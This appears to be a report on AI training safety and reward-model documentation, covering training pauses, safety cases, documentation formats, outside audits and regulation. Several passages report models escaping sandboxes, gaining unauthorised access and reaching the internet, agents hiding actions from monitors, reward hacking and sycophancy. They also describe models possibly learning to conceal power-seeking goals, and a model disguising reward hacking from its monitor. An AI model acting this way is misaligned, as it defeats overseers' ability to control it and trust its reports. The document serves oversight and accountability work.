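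The company paused training again after disclosing in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. This time the pause lasted several weeks and covered only the higher-risk environments for models it had not yet released. During the pause, it built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a sandbox, and adapted it so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for a better version of the classifier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported the pause, based on the company's own post. A commentary on LessWrong, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, calls the training pause plausibly a lot more expensive than the company's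 separate pause in cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI took a similar approach that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company then decided workload by workload what could resume, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Under a new rule for the most serious monitoring alerts, the people on duty are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default when they are unsure, whereas at Anthropic some environments had kept running because a reviewer doubted the warning.

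In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face attack. In the replay, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Replaying an old incident is a relatively easy way to rehearse, though it tests the monitor only on an attack its designers already knew about.

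After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It resumed on October 1, after cutting off internet access and having its own agents search for ways out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

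### Safety cases for training runs

Pauses like these were reactions to incidents, whereas a safety case puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied it to decisions about both developing and deploying AI systems.

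OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because it is harder to argue rigorously about AI models than about aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model.

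For the reward, part of such a case might look like this invented one:

| Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| No environment rewards cheating | A current certificate for every environment in the manifest | An edit to any environment |
| Graders don't see the chain of thought | Tests with altered reasoning in every environment | A new template or extraction program |
| Monitors would detect reward hacking | Detection rate on known examples | A way of cheating unlike those examples |
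| The team can undo a bad stage of training | A saved checkpoint and a rehearsed restoration | A missing or damaged checkpoint |

Each claim holds only for particular versions of the parts, so the case should include the hash of the manifest it covers. If somebody edits a rubric during the run, the team has to check which claims still hold.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should review datasets both automatically and by hand, and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit an environment. They should also track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, and block further training if this passes a set threshold. They should store the agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

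*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the approval procedure, which is stricter than the one in the 2025 framework. Someone other than the safety case's author looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new finding may invalidate the case, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

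Individual vetoes are stronger than a recommendation that management can overrule, but all three people work for the company that wants the model. thezvi doubts the guidelines would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice.

The dissent report also depends on employees who feel free to disagree. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they had acted within the working norms of the time and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The letter gives one side of a dispute and doesn't show that anyone has withheld a dissent report, but a company whose approval procedure relies on internal criticism has to take such fears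 seriously.

By November, the proposal had become at least partly company practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is looser than requiring approval. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements OpenAI signed that month with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases.

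On December 1, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, described a proposal by OpenAI's leaders to extend the idea to the whole industry. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. At the first level, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. The report also mentions that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, which the company described as unrelated to any safety incident.

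## Writing the documentation

Documentation is for people who don't already know the reward model, such as an engineer who inherits it, a team that wants to use it with another policy, or an auditor who arrives after its developers have left. It should also record the results of earlier checks. If an auditor measures a length bias in March and keeps the number in private notes, people who use the model in September won't know to allow for it.

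### What a reader has to find out

The manifest identifies the parts of a reward model. Someone deciding whether to use it also has to find out

- what it is meant to reward, and whose judgement sets that standard
- which preference data went into it
- where people have tested it, including which policy wrote the test answers
- where it fails
- which policies its developers have trained with it
- what changed since the last version, and why.

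The list of policies matters because, as with the goblin habit, removing a reward doesn't remove what policies have already learned from it.

Four established formats cover parts of this list. A datasheet describes a dataset. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) reprints part of the original template, which includes questions about why the dataset exists and which tasks it should not be used for. A model card, a format from 2019, describes one trained model, including its intended use, test results and limitations. A system card covers a whole product and usually concentrates on safety tests. A Reward Report describes what a system optimises for and how that changes over time.

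| What the reader needs | Datasheet | Model card | System card | Reward Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the dataset exists | Intended use | What the product is for | The goal, and the measures in the reward |
| Training data | In detail | In summary | In outline | How data comes in, including after release |
| Tests | None | Results, often by group | Many, on the finished product | Results, and whether they predict live behaviour |
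| Failures | Gaps and biases in the data | Limitations | Failures of the product | Known reward hacking |
| Policies trained | Earlier uses of the dataset | No field | Only the product itself | No field |
| Changes | Maintenance and corrections | Version and date | Comparison with earlier models | Change log with reasons |

Neither the model card nor the Reward Report has a field for listing the policies trained with a reward model, so a team has to add one. A system card could also record this link by listing the version of every reward model used to train the product.

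### The case for Reward Reports

Model cards and datasheets describe something at one moment. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is too little for systems that keep changing in response to their users. They distinguish three kinds of feedback, which a chatbot can illustrate:

- Control feedback: each reply depends on the conversation so far, although the model stays the same.
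- Behaviour feedback: developers use people's ratings to change the model.
- Exogenous feedback: the chatbot changes the world around it, for example how people search the web, and so changes the conditions in which it works.

A developer could publish a new model card for every version, but Gilbert and colleagues think this would leave gaps. A later update can undo earlier efforts to limit harm, and separate cards don't draw attention to this. Model cards also don't explain why the designers chose a particular learning method, what they expected from it or what evidence would change their minds. And many people use a model through an interface that looks the same when the model behind it changes.

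The GPT-4o update of April 2025 supports the argument for Reward Reports. A model card would have contained the evaluation results, which looked good. A Reward Report would have needed an entry describing the new signal from thumbs-up ratings, the reason for adding it and its known failure modes. Writing that entry might have prompted somebody to test for flattery, though earlier discussions of the risk had not.

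The paper's main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback. Outsiders wrote the report, with some help from Meta's team. The table shows the six sections of the format and what the outsiders could put in each.

| Section | What belongs in it | What the BlenderBot 3 report contains |
|---|---|---|
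| System details | Owner, dates, contact | Meta's team and the start of training, but no single contact |
| Optimization intent | Goals, measures inside and outside the reward, known failures | Several possible goals without a fixed priority; user votes and safety classifiers |
| Institutional interface | People affected, explanations, ways to object | Users can see whether a reply relied on a web search, but can object only by voting it down and leaving feedback |
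| Implementation | How the reward works, how the team measures it, where data comes from | General descriptions; the fields for measurement and engineering tricks are blank |
| Evaluation | Tests, and how far to trust them | Detailed results, with doubts about them |
| System maintenance | Update schedule, events that require an update, change log | No schedule, no defined events and no changes by January 2023 |

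The evaluation section is the most useful. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 4% of the large model's messages and marked about 1% as off topic, so the votes may reflect only very good and very bad replies. Paid testers had conversations of only 15 messages, much shorter than many real ones. Both facts would matter to anyone who later trained a reward model on this feedback.

Other parts show how little outsiders can document. They ask how Meta will weigh users' votes against labels from paid workers, but have no answer. With no changes to record, they fill much of the change log with a description of a different Meta project.

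There is little sign that developers have adopted Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues set up a public repository for them, but the BlenderBot example doesn't show a developer maintaining a report over several versions. A 2026 paper on documenting training runs lists six formats as widely used, including datasheets and model cards but not Reward Reports. The omission is weak evidence, since the paper is about a different kind of documentation.

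### Systems with several parts

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) gives another argument against relying on model cards, using BlenderBot 3 as an example. BlenderBot 3 combined several models, including a classifier for hostile users that depended on user feedback, judgements by paid workers and a set of safety classifiers. A separate card for each model would give its results in isolation, but wouldn't help anyone find out why the whole system had failed. The same is true of a reward that combines a reward model, a rubric and a program check, so it needs one document for the combination, including the weights, as well as a short card for each part.

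Mehta and colleagues also criticise Reward Reports for not tracking performance on fixed measures over time. They suggest running the same standard tests for every edition. Gilbert led the work on Reward Reports and Mehta helped write the BlenderBot example, so their judgement isn't independent, and their criticism is more credible than their praise.

American agencies have had to write environmental impact statements since the 1970s. These statements often became justifications for projects instead of a way to hold anyone responsible for the effects, and reward model documentation could fail in the same way. The duty to answer every public comment worked better. A team could copy it by promising a written answer to everyone who reports a fault in a reward model.

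### Why exact formulas are worth printing

Another example by Gilbert and colleagues describes a hypothetical system that smooths motorway traffic by guiding some of the cars. Its report gives the reward at each moment, with all its constants:

reward = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × sum of max(1 − h, 0).

Here v is the overall speed of the traffic in metres per second, and h is each guided car's gap to the vehicle ahead, in seconds. The sum covers all guided cars.

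If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and every gap is at least one second, the reward is 20. Suppose one car closes to a dangerous 0.4 seconds behind another, and overall speed rises to 20.1. The reward becomes 25 − 4.9 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 20.04, so tailgating has increased it. The penalty for this near miss is only 0.06, whereas a crash would end the simulation and the system would lose its later rewards. A reader who knew only that the reward "encourages smooth and safe traffic" could not have found this weakness.

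The change log in this example also includes the reasons for changes. The designers lengthened the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres because the system earned less reward on the real road than in simulation, and a review found that the shorter simulated road left too little room for traffic waves to form.

### Cards for prompts and failed attempts

A prompted grader may have no trained weights of its own to describe, so a model card fits it badly. *What You Prompt Is What You Get* (Caut, Zenebe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a prompt card, which keeps most sections of a model card and adds sections for data inserted into the prompt, background material such as worked examples, the structure of the prompt, and data security.

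One of Caut and colleagues' applications turns football statistics into written descriptions of players. They point out that calling a professional "below average" makes sense only in comparison with other professionals. Words such as "good" and "poor" in a grader's prompt have the same problem, so the grader's card should specify which answers set the standard.

The prompt card leaves out the model card's sections on metrics and evaluation data. A grader's card should include both, because people who use the grader need to know how often its verdicts match human verdicts and which answers were used to measure this.

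A release history omits failed attempts, so a new colleague may repeat them. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) recommends writing a card for every round of development, including those that end without a release. The format is designed for applications that use language models, but it also suits prompted graders because it covers the rubric, its weights, the judging model and the agreement between human reviewers.

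One example comes from Redo.io, a nonprofit that produces statistical reports for court claims about racial disparities in California. In the second round, the reports averaged 0.92 out of 1 from the judging model and 0.88 from three experts. The team still decided not to release. The reports had scored only about 0.75 from the judging model on two of the nine criteria, and the experts' agreement was only 0.08 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa.

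After the first round, the team gave its weakest criterion five times the weight of the others when choosing a model. In the second round, the judging model's score on that criterion rose by 0.05, while the experts' score fell by 0.02. The card lets anyone who later proposes the same change see how little the scores moved. It can't show why, because the team had also changed the prompt and the background material. Komarla and Szymanski acknowledge this limit and add that lawyers, who are among the reports' intended users, would struggle to read the card's notation.

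### A complete short card

This invented card describes the learned reward model in the customer-service company's reward:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | HelpScore 2.0.0, weights 58c0, manifest attached |
| Owner | A named engineer, with an address for reporting faults |
| Meant to reward | Replies that solve the customer's problem correctly and politely, as experienced support staff judge it |
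| Training data | 42,000 comparisons of replies, 36,000 in English and 6,000 in German. Two raters agreed on 74% of the 1,000 pairs that both judged |
| Tests | 2,000 new pairs of replies from policy A's starting model. It agreed with most of three support staff on 81% of the 1,600 English pairs and 68% of the 400 German pairs |
| Tested range | In a trial run, staff saw replies improve up to a KL divergence of 12 and get worse beyond it |
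| Known bias | Length. On 400 pairs with one padded reply, it preferred the padded reply in 63%; staff did so in 41% |
| Do not use | To score replies about refunds. On 300 test pairs, it scored a refund that broke company rules above a correct refusal in 58% |
| Policies trained with it | A, with a weight of 0.6 beside a rubric; C, as the only reward |
| Change log | Version 2.0.0, March 3, 2026. New instructions tell raters to count needless apologies as a fault, after customer complaints. Added the German comparisons. Preference for padded replies fell from 71% in version 1.4.0 to 63%. The winner changed in 41 of 500 stored pairs; a reviewer read them and judged 6 of the changes wrong |

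A team that wants to train a German assistant can see that 68% is well above guessing but much lower than the English result. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Together, the refund entry and the list of policies show that somebody should test A and C for granting refunds too easily.

### Vague and checkable entries

If the bias entry had been "may favour longer replies", no test could have proved it wrong, because "may" covers both a reward model with a strong bias and one with none. Readers also couldn't have judged whether the bias was large enough to matter.

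The entry with numbers gives the feature, the size of the test, the result and what people chose. Another team can repeat the test on the same version. If they find 80% instead of 63%, the pairs differ, the reward model differs or the card is wrong. The number also gives the next version a baseline to improve on.

Peng and colleagues tested how far published documentation could support this kind of checking. They took ten model cards and ten datasheets and tried to rewrite them as formal engineering requirements. On average, 83% of the sentences in the model cards and 88% of those in the datasheets contained relevant information. The sample is skewed towards good documentation because the researchers looked for high-quality examples in papers that cite the original formats. Even so, they found repetition and uneven detail. One datasheet for chest X-rays, for example, described the radiologists'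 labels three times in different words.

The rewriting also showed that making a statement more precise can remove uncertainty the writer meant to express. One datasheet described an image collection as "believed to be more representative". One of the requirement formats uses "shall" in every statement, which turns that belief into a guarantee. If a reward model's developers suspect a bias but haven't measured it, they should say so in the card and include who will test for it and by when.

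### What published cards look like

Most published documentation falls short of this. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues, which found that quality varied widely and that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. Someone choosing a reward model needs those sections most.

In their 2025 survey of Hugging Face, Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of the models. The median card had 238 words. The average was 436 because a few cards were very long, the longest with over 18 million characters. A short card can still be good. The HelpScore card fits all its fields into about 240 words, which is close to the median.

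Model cards also get shorter as developers build new models from old ones. A derived model's card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Some of this shortening is reasonable, since a card can refer to the parent's card for details that haven't changed.

This excuse is weaker for reward models. They usually start from a general language model, whose card can describe the architecture and pre-training but not what the reward model learned from the preference data or how the reward model fails. Laufer and colleagues didn't analyse reward models separately, so it is unknown whether reward model cards are better or worse than average.

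### What a program can fill in

Automatic generation could make documentation less work, but it suits some fields better than others. Komarla and Szymanski label most fields of their card as a record, such as a date or model name; a derived value, which someone computes from results; or a choice, which needs a reason. Applied to the HelpScore card, this gives:

| Where the content comes from | Fields |
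|---|---|
| Manifest and logs | Version, hashes, number of comparisons, policies trained, release date |
| Test programs, using stored human judgements | Agreement rates, preference for padded replies, refund result, changed winners |
| A person | What the model should reward, why the team changed it, which uses to forbid |

A program should copy the computed values into the card, because people make mistakes when they copy them by hand. On the criteria about sample size, Redo.io's judging model gave a score of 1.00 and the experts gave 0.80. The judge's score minus the experts' is +0.20, but the published card lists −0.20. A reader who trusted the card would think the judging model was too strict on these criteria, when it was more lenient than the experts.

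*Workflow Cards* (2026) describes software that generates a card from the logs of a single run. The card lists the code version, timing, hardware, software, steps and main inputs and outputs, and nobody edits it afterwards. A tilde marks any value the logs didn't capture, so that gaps remain visible.

The researchers tested how well language models could answer questions from such cards. In one test, they combined the real model and dataset cards of five projects with a workflow card for each. The answers scored 0.61 out of 1 with all the cards and 0.27 without the workflow card. However, 13 of the 33 questions were about the workflow, and a language model had invented the run details because no public workflow cards existed. The test shows that the format can hold information that other cards lack, but not whether cards made from real logs are accurate.

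The other test used real logs from the training of a climate forecasting model. Answers based on the workflow card scored nearly twice as high as answers from language models that had to query the log database. A human rater found the same pattern. A prepared summary has an advantage on questions it was designed to answer, but that advantage would also help an auditor with a few hours to examine a training run.

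### Cards written by language models

Language models can also draft entries from existing documents. Zhang and colleagues asked ten of them to complete a card for each of 2,541 papers about AI models and datasets. They compared the results with reference cards based on the papers, the code repositories and the Hugging Face pages.

The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, filled in 79% of the expected fields on model cards and 70% on dataset cards. A panel of language models judged its text mostly accurate and gave its model cards 4.55 out of 5 for quality. GPT-5-Mini had the second-highest quality score, 4.28, but filled in only 22% of the fields on model cards, so fluent, accurate text doesn't mean that a card is complete.

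Averaged over the ten models, completeness was above 70% for explicit facts such as model details and performance, but below 50% for ethical considerations and maintenance, which papers often cover only briefly. Giving the best model the code and web pages as well hardly helped, so part of the problem was its difficulty finding scattered facts in long documents.

These figures may overstate the performance of the winner, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, because it had selected the source passages for the reference cards and so influenced the standard the researchers judged it against. Language models also wrote the reference cards, and people checked a sample.

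When several models write the same entry, their drafts can agree simply because all the models lacked the same information, so comparing the drafts may not catch errors. Three models drafted the same entries while the researchers were building the reference cards. Their drafts were especially similar on ethical considerations, mainly because the sources contained so little on the subject.

Zhang and colleagues advise treating generated cards as drafts for a person to review. For a reward model, the greatest danger is a plausible sentence about a decision that nobody made. If the team never discussed refunds, a language model could still write that the reward model is "suitable for general customer support", and a later reader would take this for the owner's judgement. The program should therefore leave the entries on the reward model's purpose and forbidden uses blank for the owner to write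 personally.

A release gate can require that these fields be filled in, but it can't check that the entries are true. The reviewer of each new version should therefore pick two or three numbers from the card and rerun the tests behind them.

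## Letting outsiders check the records

The reviewer who reruns a few numbers from a reward model's card usually works for the company that trained the model. Customers, regulators and independent researchers may not want to rely on that reviewer alone, but how much they can check themselves depends on what the developer lets them see.

### What each level of access can establish

The table uses the customer-service company, whose reward model HelpScore 2.0.0 helped to train policy A.

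| Access | A claim the auditor can test | A claim the auditor can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The card gives a result for each language in the training data | HelpScore prefers padded replies in 63% of pairs |
| Queries to the finished model | Policy A grants fewer than 1% of refund requests that break company rules | HelpScore caused the wrong refunds |
| Queries to the reward model | HelpScore prefers padded replies in 63% of pairs | The company used this version to train policy A |
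| Weights, data, logs and staff | The company trained policy A with manifest c46b, and no grader received the chain of thought | Policy A will behave well in situations that nobody has tried |

Readers of published documents can look for gaps and contradictions. For example, they can spot the wrong sign in Redo.io's card by comparing it with the other numbers there, but they wouldn't notice a false number that was consistent with the rest.

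An auditor who can query the finished model might send it 300 requests for refunds that company rules forbid. If the model refuses them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that its error rate on such requests is below 1%. If it grants 40, the auditor has found a fault but can't tell whether the reward model, the rubric or the supervised examples caused it. The auditor also has to trust that customers get the same version of the model.

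An auditor who can query the reward model can run a counterfactual audit on new pairs without seeing the company's weights or preference data. But the company could connect the auditor to a repaired reward model while still training with the faulty one.

An auditor needs the training records to check that the stored reward model scored every episode. The auditor can draw logged episodes at random, score them again with the stored model and compare the results with the logged scores. If a different version had scored 3% of the episodes, a random sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor also needs to talk to staff, because logs don't record the reason for every decision. For example, only Anthropic's reviewers could have explained why they dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments.

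Even with full access, outsiders can't tell how policy A would have turned out with a different reward. Someone would have to retrain it with that reward to find out.

### Redwood Research's review of an OpenAI investigation

In 2026, OpenAI ran a new automatic detection system on earlier reinforcement learning runs and discovered that graders in some of them had been able to read the policy's chain of thought. The same fault had also occurred at Anthropic. OpenAI then investigated whether the fault had reduced monitorability, meaning how well people can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely.

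OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research before publication, and staff from both organisations discussed it in detail. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* bases its assessment of the evidence on OpenAI's post and these discussions. The reviewer doesn't report having access to the logs, the graders or the models' weights.

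OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence. It compared a grader that could read the reasoning with one that couldn't, and they agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't read it and had slightly different prompts. It also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it didn't rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

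The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. He considered the evidence moderately strong because it ruled out a large and easily measured effect. His personal judgement, not based on any calculation, was that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying these models.

The evidence could not exclude a small effect on the grader. If two graders without access to the reasoning disagree in 3% of cases only because their prompts differ, the comparison can't detect another 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning. A small effect could still matter in a very long training run. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. Suppose that in 0.1% of those, the policy mentioned a power-seeking goal in its reasoning and got a lower reward for it. The policy might learn to stop mentioning such goals, and if the rest of its reasoning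 stayed the same, the monitorability score would not change.

The affected share in this scenario is 1.5% × 0.1%, or 15 episodes in a million. (The review gives 150 in a million, which would be right for 1% instead of 0.1%.) The reviewer argued that even such a small fraction of OpenAI's training might involve more reinforcement learning than almost any study of how quickly training damages monitorability. The corrected figure is a tenth of his, so the comparison is less certain.

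He estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to hide misaligned goals or similar warning signs. If it had, OpenAI would have lost evidence of misalignment, and later models trained on these models' outputs could inherit the problem. He still expected the models' reasoning to reveal most attempts at harmful actions.

OpenAI also reported experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning and found no change in several of the reasoning's properties. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. The reviewer found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI had measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. But a habit of occasionally mentioning a misaligned goal might disappear much faster, so he suggested further experiments on properties like that.

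The outside review improved OpenAI's post. The reviewer had struggled to evaluate key claims in the first version, and OpenAI then added answers to all of his most important questions. The review doesn't list those questions, so its readers can't tell which facts OpenAI added because of it.

OpenAI still withheld how much compute it used for reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. The reviewer called this the most important fact missing from the post, because outsiders need it to judge whether a small effect on the grader could have changed the policy. OpenAI staff also told him they thought the scenario with power-seeking goals was unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons.

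His verdict therefore depended on how much he trusted OpenAI. If he assumed that the missing facts supported its conclusion, the post looked very reasonable. If he used only the evidence he had, it looked somewhat weaker. If he assumed that OpenAI had reported selectively, it was "absolutely not convincing". An auditor with access to the logs could have relied less on trust, for example by checking whether the affected episodes that mentioned power-seeking goals got lower rewards.

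### What European law requires

OpenAI shared its draft voluntarily, but the European Union's AI Act gives regulators a right to some information about training. The duties in Article 53 of the Act apply to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission dates these duties from August 2, 2025, and its *Article 53* page has the current text, as amended in July 2026.

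Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must keep up-to-date technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model and how it performed in evaluations. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, and national authorities can request it. Companies that build products on the model get separate information about its capabilities and limitations. The public gets only a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models don't have to write the first two documents, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

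A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Its chapter on documentation, the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), includes a *Model Documentation Form* that turns the main part of Annex XI into separate entries. These entries are the most relevant to rewards:

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
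|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods, key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for (about 400 words) | On request | On request | No |
| How and why the provider made the key design choices (about 200 words) | On request | On request | No |
| How the provider obtained, selected and annotated data (about 300 words) | On request | On request | No |
| How the provider cleaned and processed data (about 300 words) | On request | On request | Yes |
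| Proof of the model's authenticity, such as a hash | On request | On request | No |

Even regulators can request only the entries strictly necessary for their task, and they must state the legal basis and purpose of each request. National authorities must also go through the AI Office.

Neither Article 53 nor the form mentions reward models. The form's sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and then trains on "a dataset of human preferences". A provider who gave an equally general answer could leave out the number of graders, their weights and their versions. A separate reward model would probably not need its own documentation, since a model that only returns a score is hardly general-purpose.

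The code requires providers to update the documentation when relevant information changes. But it might not have required a new entry for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which OpenAI added a reward signal from thumbs-up ratings. If OpenAI had described its training as broadly as the sample answer does, the description would still have been accurate after the update.

The code is stronger on keeping records. Providers who sign it must keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, and protect them from unintended alterations. But it doesn't prescribe a way for outsiders to check that the provider hasn't deliberately rewritten them. A company that builds on the model can ask for additional information it needs to understand the model's limitations, and the provider must normally answer within 14 days. The company could ask about a known bias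 in the reward, for example, although the provider can refuse to reveal trade secrets.

### Independent audits in American state law

European regulators can request documents, but Article 53 doesn't make providers hire an independent auditor. Illinois was the first U.S. state to require providers to hire one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) was signed into law in early July 2026 (on July 6 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, or July 7 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)).

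| Law | Outside assessment | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary assessment by approved organisations | January 1, 2027 |

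The audit duty in Illinois covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for reinforcement learning. If a company crosses these thresholds later, the duty begins after 90 days. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result of the audit.

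The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, describing and justifying what it removed. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

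Reward models don't appear in the Act's definitions or audit rules. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, which include following its own published framework for catastrophic risks. If a company promises in its framework that no grader will see the chain of thought, an auditor can ask for the logs and check. But the auditor may have no reason to look at graders if the framework doesn't mention them. The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident, so a model that only flatters users would fall outside it.

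Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of suitable auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

California is trying to organise this market without making audits compulsory. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the governor approved the bill on September 9, 2026. Senator McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, with requirements for their expertise and methods. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency.

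### Voluntary standards

A company can also follow standards that no law requires. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. Independent bodies can certify that a company meets them, but the certificate covers the management process and doesn't show that any particular reward model is sound. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is voluntary guidance with no certification.

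Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, compared public model cards with the "Zero Draft" for documenting datasets and models, which a consortium organised by NIST is preparing as a possible international standard. They found that 753,881 of about 2.3 million models on Hugging Face, or 33%, had no documentation file. In a sample of 16 documented models, they saw no relation between how detailed a card's headings were and how often the model was downloaded. The sample is tiny, but if the pattern is general, developers gain few users by documenting more and will need another reason to do it.

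### The dispute over disclosure

The main argument for disclosure is accountability. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), Gilbert, Dean and colleagues argue that the harms of most machine learning come from its outputs, which outsiders can test afterwards, but that much of the risk in reinforcement learning comes from how designers specify the task. They therefore think that outsiders should be able to examine those decisions before the system goes into use, and that the decisions should be open to outside audit and to challenge in court.

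The white paper's examples include YouTube, which achieved its goal of one billion hours of viewing per day while critics accused it of promoting extreme videos. If a recommendation system does harm, a regulator who can see only the recommendations would find it difficult to tell whether to blame individual videos or the company's decision to maximise viewing time. The paper is mostly about recommendations, traffic and power grids, but the same problem arises with a chatbot trained on users' ratings.

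Disclosure also helps people find errors, such as the tailgating flaw in the traffic system's reward formula. This benefit depends on someone reading the formula, and most published rewards will have few expert readers.

Companies have several reasons to refuse outsiders access to these records. Preference data is expensive to collect, and a competitor could copy a published reward model at almost no cost. Training logs may contain private conversations or working attacks on computer systems. Some people also worry that a published reward model would be easier to game.

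Keeping a reward secret does little to prevent gaming during training, because the policy can find weaknesses by trying different answers and receiving scores. OpenAI's models, for example, learned to mention goblins because of a reward that the company had never published.

Publication is riskier when people outside the company can benefit from a high score. If the customer-service company paid contractors according to HelpScore's ratings, those who had read about its length bias could pad their replies. A published rubric may also end up in the training data of later models, which could learn what graders look for.

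Developers have a stronger reason to keep monitors and unpublished tests secret, because these are useful only while nobody has prepared for them. When Claude Mythos Preview disguised reward hacking from Anthropic's monitor, it could both read the monitor's reasoning and try repeatedly. The experiment doesn't show how much each advantage helped, but a careful developer would publish neither the monitor's prompt nor its reasoning. A retired rubric is much safer to publish, provided current graders don't rely on similar wording.

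### Confidential audits, published hashes and summaries

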